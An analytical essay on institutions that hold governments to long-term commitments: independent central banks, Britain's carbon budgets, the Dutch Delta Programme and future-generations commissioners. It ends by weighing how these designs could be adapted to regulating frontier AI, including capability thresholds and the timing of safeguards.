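The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government may abandon its best plan even if it cares only about its citizens' welfare. Inflation is the standard example. Suppose workers and employers agree wages for the coming year, expecting prices to stay the same. If prices then rise, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and employers hire more people. Let each percentage point of unexpected inflation be worth 10 points of welfare, and let inflation itself cost the square of its rate:

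welfare = 10 × (inflation − expected inflation) − inflation²

When everyone expects zero inflation, a government that keeps it at zero scores 0, while one that raises it to 5% scores 25, the highest possible. But workers can work this out, so they demand 5% more pay in advance. The government still does best by choosing 5%, which now scores −25, because zero inflation would make labour too expensive and score −50. The country ends up with 5% inflation and no extra jobs. An unbreakable promise of zero inflation would have scored 0.

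Handing the decision to a central banker who weighs the harm from inflation at five times its actual size removes most of this loss. The banker would choose 1% inflation, everyone would expect 1%, and welfare would be −1.

The government in this example takes every later cost into account, so a short planning horizon is not the root of the problem. Elections can make the problem worse if the jobs come before the vote and the higher prices come after it. A longer horizon helps if the government will face the same choice many times and wants people to believe its next promise.

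The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* applies the argument to floods. A government may announce that it will never compensate flood victims, but it will want to help them once they have lost their homes. People know this from experience, so they don't believe the announcement.

The theory attracted attention because US inflation had reached 10.5% in 1975 and 9.6% in 1981. It became one of the most influential explanations of this inflation, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2003), although oil prices also played a part. Many countries then made their central banks more independent. Typically, legislators give the bank a goal such as stable prices, appoint its governors for long terms and forbid ministers to give them orders. Supporters of independence think this protection from political pressure lets a bank steer people's expectations of inflation (Bolhuis, Mano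 and Thorell, 2026).

Carney pointed out that central banks look only two to three years ahead when they set interest rates. They can still serve a goal that lasts for decades, because keeping inflation low in each short period keeps prices stable over thirty years.

Countries with more independent central banks tend to have lower inflation. In *Long run inflation*, Romelli (2025) reviews earlier studies and notes that the short-run link appears mainly in advanced economies. The full paper of the same title (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) finds a much larger effect in the long run. A European Central Bank study measured credibility by how closely inflation matched official targets. A reform of average size raised credibility by 6% after ten years, according to the Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026).

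The ECB says that central bank independence lowers inflation, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the cause is hard to establish. Voters who hate inflation may demand both an independent bank and low inflation, as many people think happened in Germany. Many countries also adopted inflation targets and opened their markets to cheaper imports in the same years that they reformed their central banks. The link between independence and inflation seems to have weakened as those changes spread.

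Politicians can also weaken a central bank's independence without changing the law. In *Central bank independence*, Eijffinger and de Haan report that reforms after 2016 increased legal independence in 35 cases and reduced it in seven. Yet Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, found that governments increasingly chose governors for political reasons, particularly after reforms meant to keep politics out. Banks with such governors had less independence in practice. Independence therefore depends on politicians accepting it when they appoint governors as well as when they pass laws.

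### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 divides the country's long-run goal for greenhouse gas emissions, now net zero by 2050, into *carbon budgets*. Each budget caps total emissions over five years, and ministers must set it about twelve years before it begins. The independent Climate Change Committee advises on the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress.

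Ministers who set a carbon budget twelve years ahead leave most of the effort to their successors, so the promise is easy to make. The yearly progress reports matter because they show whether current policies are enough to meet the budgets. The latest, the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), was published in June.

| Carbon budget | Years | Committee's assessment |
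|---|---|---|
| First to third | 2008–2022 | Met |
| Fourth | 2023–2027 | Well on track |
| Fifth | 2028–2032 | Credible policies in place |
| Sixth | 2033–2037 | Credible plans, or plans with only some risks, for about three-fifths of the cuts needed |
| Seventh | 2038–2042 | Government had proposed a level in line with the committee's advice |

Britain's emissions are now 50% below their 1990 level. Not all of that fall is due to the Act, because emissions were already falling before 2008, and recession, high energy prices and the closure of heavy industry have also reduced them. The fourth and fifth budgets were set before the net zero target, so Britain has to cut emissions by more than those budgets require to stay on course for it.

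Almost half of the reduction in emissions since 2008 came from electricity supply, where most households didn't have to change anything. The next cuts depend on people replacing their cars and boilers. The government's plan of October 2025 projects slower progress on transport and buildings than the previous government's plan did. Technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air are meant to provide 17% of the cuts between 2031 and 2037, but the plan gives little detail on how to expand them. The committee can tell Parliament that this leaves too much for later, but it can't order the government to do more.

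Parliament can repeal the Climate Change Act by an ordinary majority. Only a handful of MPs opposed it in 2008, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party wins the next general election. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) disputes her reasons. Reform UK, which Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) calls a major force in British politics, also campaigns against net zero. Three successive carbon budgets survived changes of prime minister while the main parties agreed on the goal. The next election may show how much protection the Act gives without that agreement.

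After missing several of its annual emissions targets, Scotland switched to five-year budgets under a 2024 law, according to the Climate Change Committee's *CCC Mitigation Monitoring Framework*. The looser system allows for a cold winter or a recession, but it also gives a government longer before it has to admit failure.

### Dutch flood defences and decisions set in advance

Flood defences take so long to build that a country can't wait until it knows how far the sea will rise. After a storm in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the country took about 45 years to complete the dams and barriers of the Delta Works. The Dutch now plan further work through the Delta Programme. According to the Delta Programme, a law in force since 2012 governs the programme, its fund and its commissioner's role. *Deltaprogramma 2027* (Nationaal Deltaprogramma, 2026) sets a goal of giving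 everyone behind the dikes a basic level of protection by 2050.

Officials review the Delta Programme's main choices every six years and sort them into decisions to take now, at the next review or later. A group of scientists and statisticians also looks for new evidence each year. Its warning that sea level rise might be accelerating led to a research programme in 2019, according to the Delta Programme's *The approach*.

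In the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026), the responsible Dutch minister told parliament that researchers studied fixed sea level rises of between half a metre and five metres, whenever they might occur, instead of relying on a forecast date. They chose this method because climate scientists regularly revise their scenarios. A new scenario changes when the country has to act, but not what it has to do at each sea level.

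At the port of IJmuiden, for example, water from a large part of the Netherlands flows out to sea, partly by gravity at low tide. Once the sea has risen by 0.4 metres, IJmuiden will have to rely entirely on pumps. The minister says such works have long lead times but doesn't give a figure. If new pumps took 15 years to plan and build and the sea rose by 8 millimetres a year, it would rise by 0.12 metres during the work, so the work would need to start when the rise reached 0.28 metres. At 12 millimetres a year, the work would need to start at 0.22 metres.

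The ministry expects to replace the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam between 2070 and 2100, mainly because it will have reached the end of its life. In September 2026, the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, said preparations should start now, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). That is a lead time of at least 44 years, or about eleven full parliamentary terms.

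Nobody can observe the floods that the programme has prevented, so its results are harder to measure than a central bank's. Its delays are easier to see. Almost three-quarters of the 2015–2021 freshwater measures that auditors examined ran late, which raised costs, according to *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026), a report by the Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms* attributes wider stagnation to "lock-ins", which keep a policy on its existing course.

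The fund keeps money from being spent on other things, but it doesn't guarantee that there is enough. The programme needs €30.8 billion up to 2050, and its expected funding is €27.4 billion, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Fund*. Verdaas wants the country to raise its total spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate-proofing from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%. The government told parliament that roads, bridges and locks from the 1950s to the 1970s also need renewal, in a letter on 1848.nl, *Prioritering en perspectief Mobiliteits- en Deltafonds* (2026).

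### Commissioners for future generations

People who aren't born yet can't vote or complain, so some countries have appointed an official to represent them. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and work towards seven broad goals, such as "a more equal Wales". It also created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise those bodies and review their conduct.

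The commissioner's strongest power is to investigate a public body. The body has to provide evidence and respond to the commissioner's recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them. Commissioners used this power only twice in ten years, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), an inquiry by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. A former commissioner, Sophie Howe, told the inquiry that the threat of an investigation had sometimes been enough.

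The Act's record is mixed. Wales's auditor general found that it was influencing long-term planning but had not produced the system-wide change its supporters intended. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, said Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals. In *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), he reports that all 13 local boards that coordinate public services are now assessing climate risks, up from half before his 2025 report. The 2025 report may have prompted some of them, but several witnesses told the inquiry that it is hard to prove the Act caused any particular decision.

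Ministers also control the commissioner's money. His office receives about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, and new accounting rules stop him from saving up for an investigation. The Welsh government rejected proposals to reserve money for prevention, arguing that public bodies should decide how to spend their own budgets. The committee wants parliament to appoint and fund the commissioner, and suggests letting the commissioner take public bodies to court.

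Israel tried a more powerful version in 2001, when its parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations. The commission reported that it could initiate bills on subjects including the environment and science (World Future Council, 2016). It could also delay legislation, according to witnesses at the Welsh inquiry. The Knesset abolished it after one term. Members objected to its cost and thought it had too much authority to interfere in their work, according to FDSD, a charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development.

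Hungary had an independent ombudsman for future generations until 1 January 2012, when a new law merged the office into a larger one and made the ombudsman a deputy. The first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, resigned that year because of the changes, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman* by Hungary's Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Parliament still elects the deputy by a two-thirds majority. The research project Converge found that the merger cut the staff to four and that the office had had limited influence on legislation.

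These bodies also have an unusually vague task. A central banker can compare inflation with a target, but people disagree about what their descendants will want. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, lists this disagreement as one reason democracies neglect the long term. An official who blocks a law on behalf of future generations can therefore look like an unelected politician, as some members of the Knesset complained.

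### What the lasting designs have in common

| Design | Measurable target | Near-term milestones | Protected money | Who reports failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent central bank | Inflation | Regular interest-rate decisions | Usually the bank's own income | Official price statistics |
| UK carbon budgets | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | Five-year budgets | None | Climate Change Committee |
| Dutch Delta Programme | Flood protection standards | Six-yearly reviews and preset sea levels | Delta Fund | Commissioner and court of audit |
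| Welsh commissioner | National indicators that don't bind individual bodies | Regular plans and reports | None | Commissioner and auditor general |

Wales has two officials who can report failure, but no binding numerical target to judge it against. Public reporting therefore seems to work better alongside a clear target. Protected money is less essential when the government mainly has to regulate other people's behaviour. Britain met its first three carbon budgets without a carbon fund comparable to the Dutch Delta Fund.

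Public institutions seem most likely to keep strong powers when their task is narrow. Politicians have mostly let central banks make decisions that affect everyone, within a limited field. Israel's commission had strong powers over a broad field and lasted one term. The Welsh commissioner, whose field is also broad, has weak powers and has lasted longer but changed less. These cases are few, but they suggest that a new body to reduce catastrophic AI risk would be more secure with a short list of dangers than with responsibility for everything AI does to society.

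### Proposals to use these designs for AI

Several writers have proposed adapting the methods of financial regulation. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* recommends supervising AI companies much as banks are supervised, by having officials collect confidential information and giving them broad discretion to act on it. GovAI acknowledges that officials might use this discretion arbitrarily and that sharing information could create security risks. Discretion also raises the problem Kydland and Prescott described, because a supervisor can make an exception whenever stopping a company looks too costly. But a fixed rule written this year may not suit next year's models.

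Other proposals would model an AI regulator on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, which the industry funds and the SEC supervises. The author of a Lawfare article suggested such a body for AI in April 2026, and the article reports that Google adopted the structure in a proposal in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body in July. Days later, the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Industry fees would protect the body's budget from politicians, but could make it dependent on the companies it oversees.

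The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes a body closer to the Climate Change Committee. The proposal would make Britain's AI institute an independent technical body that tests models and supports outside assessments of companies' safety practices, without becoming a regulator. That body could report failures without having to stop a release itself. To do the committee's job, it would also need someone else to set its target.

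AI risk has no agreed target comparable to a carbon budget. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits, with perplexity as the suggested measure. These would resemble a carbon budget in that everyone would measure the same quantity. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in how well they follow instructions or help someone build a weapon. AI companies also run many of the relevant tests themselves. Outside evaluators such as METR can report problems, but they depend largely on the access companies give them.

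The Dutch method may be the most useful to copy, because it doesn't require agreement on a date. Experts who expect AGI in 2027 and experts who expect it in 2050 could agree on what safeguards a given ability requires, and work on them could start when tests show that the ability is getting close. Safety frameworks already contain such thresholds, but companies can rewrite them. A law could fix the thresholds in place and specify who has to act.

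AI's rapid progress makes these thresholds harder to use. Suppose a safeguard takes 20 months to build and has to be ready when AI makes a company's software engineers 20 times as productive as they would be without it, a gain of 19. If that gain doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed in August 2026, it would double four times during the work. The company would have to start when the gain was only about 1.2, or 6% of the final level. In the IJmuiden example, with the slower rise, engineers could wait until the sea had risen 70% of the way.

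Kokotajlo put the gain at 1 that month, so the work would have had to start within about six weeks. But the measurements he considered ranged from 0.04 to 3, so experts could have disagreed about whether the starting point was still far off or had already passed. Dutch engineers, by contrast, can measure the sea with a gauge and have years to correct a mistake. A review every six years would be much too slow for AI, and meeting every few weeks, as central banks do, would fit better.

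International rivalry affects the four designs differently. The Netherlands benefits from its dikes even if no other country builds any, and a country can have stable prices while its neighbours don't. Carbon budgets are a closer comparison with limits on AI development, because most of the benefit from British cuts goes to people abroad, and other countries can cancel it out by emitting more. Britain nevertheless kept to its first three budgets. But a country that cuts emissions doesn't give rivals the military and economic advantages it might give them by slowing its AI companies. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI expects competition between nations to increase as AI speeds up its own development.

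A government could therefore copy the Dutch programme most easily for defences that work regardless of what other countries do. It could set up a protected fund for backup systems in hospitals and power grids, appoint an independent official to report delays, and set thresholds for expanding the work as AI agents get better at hacking.
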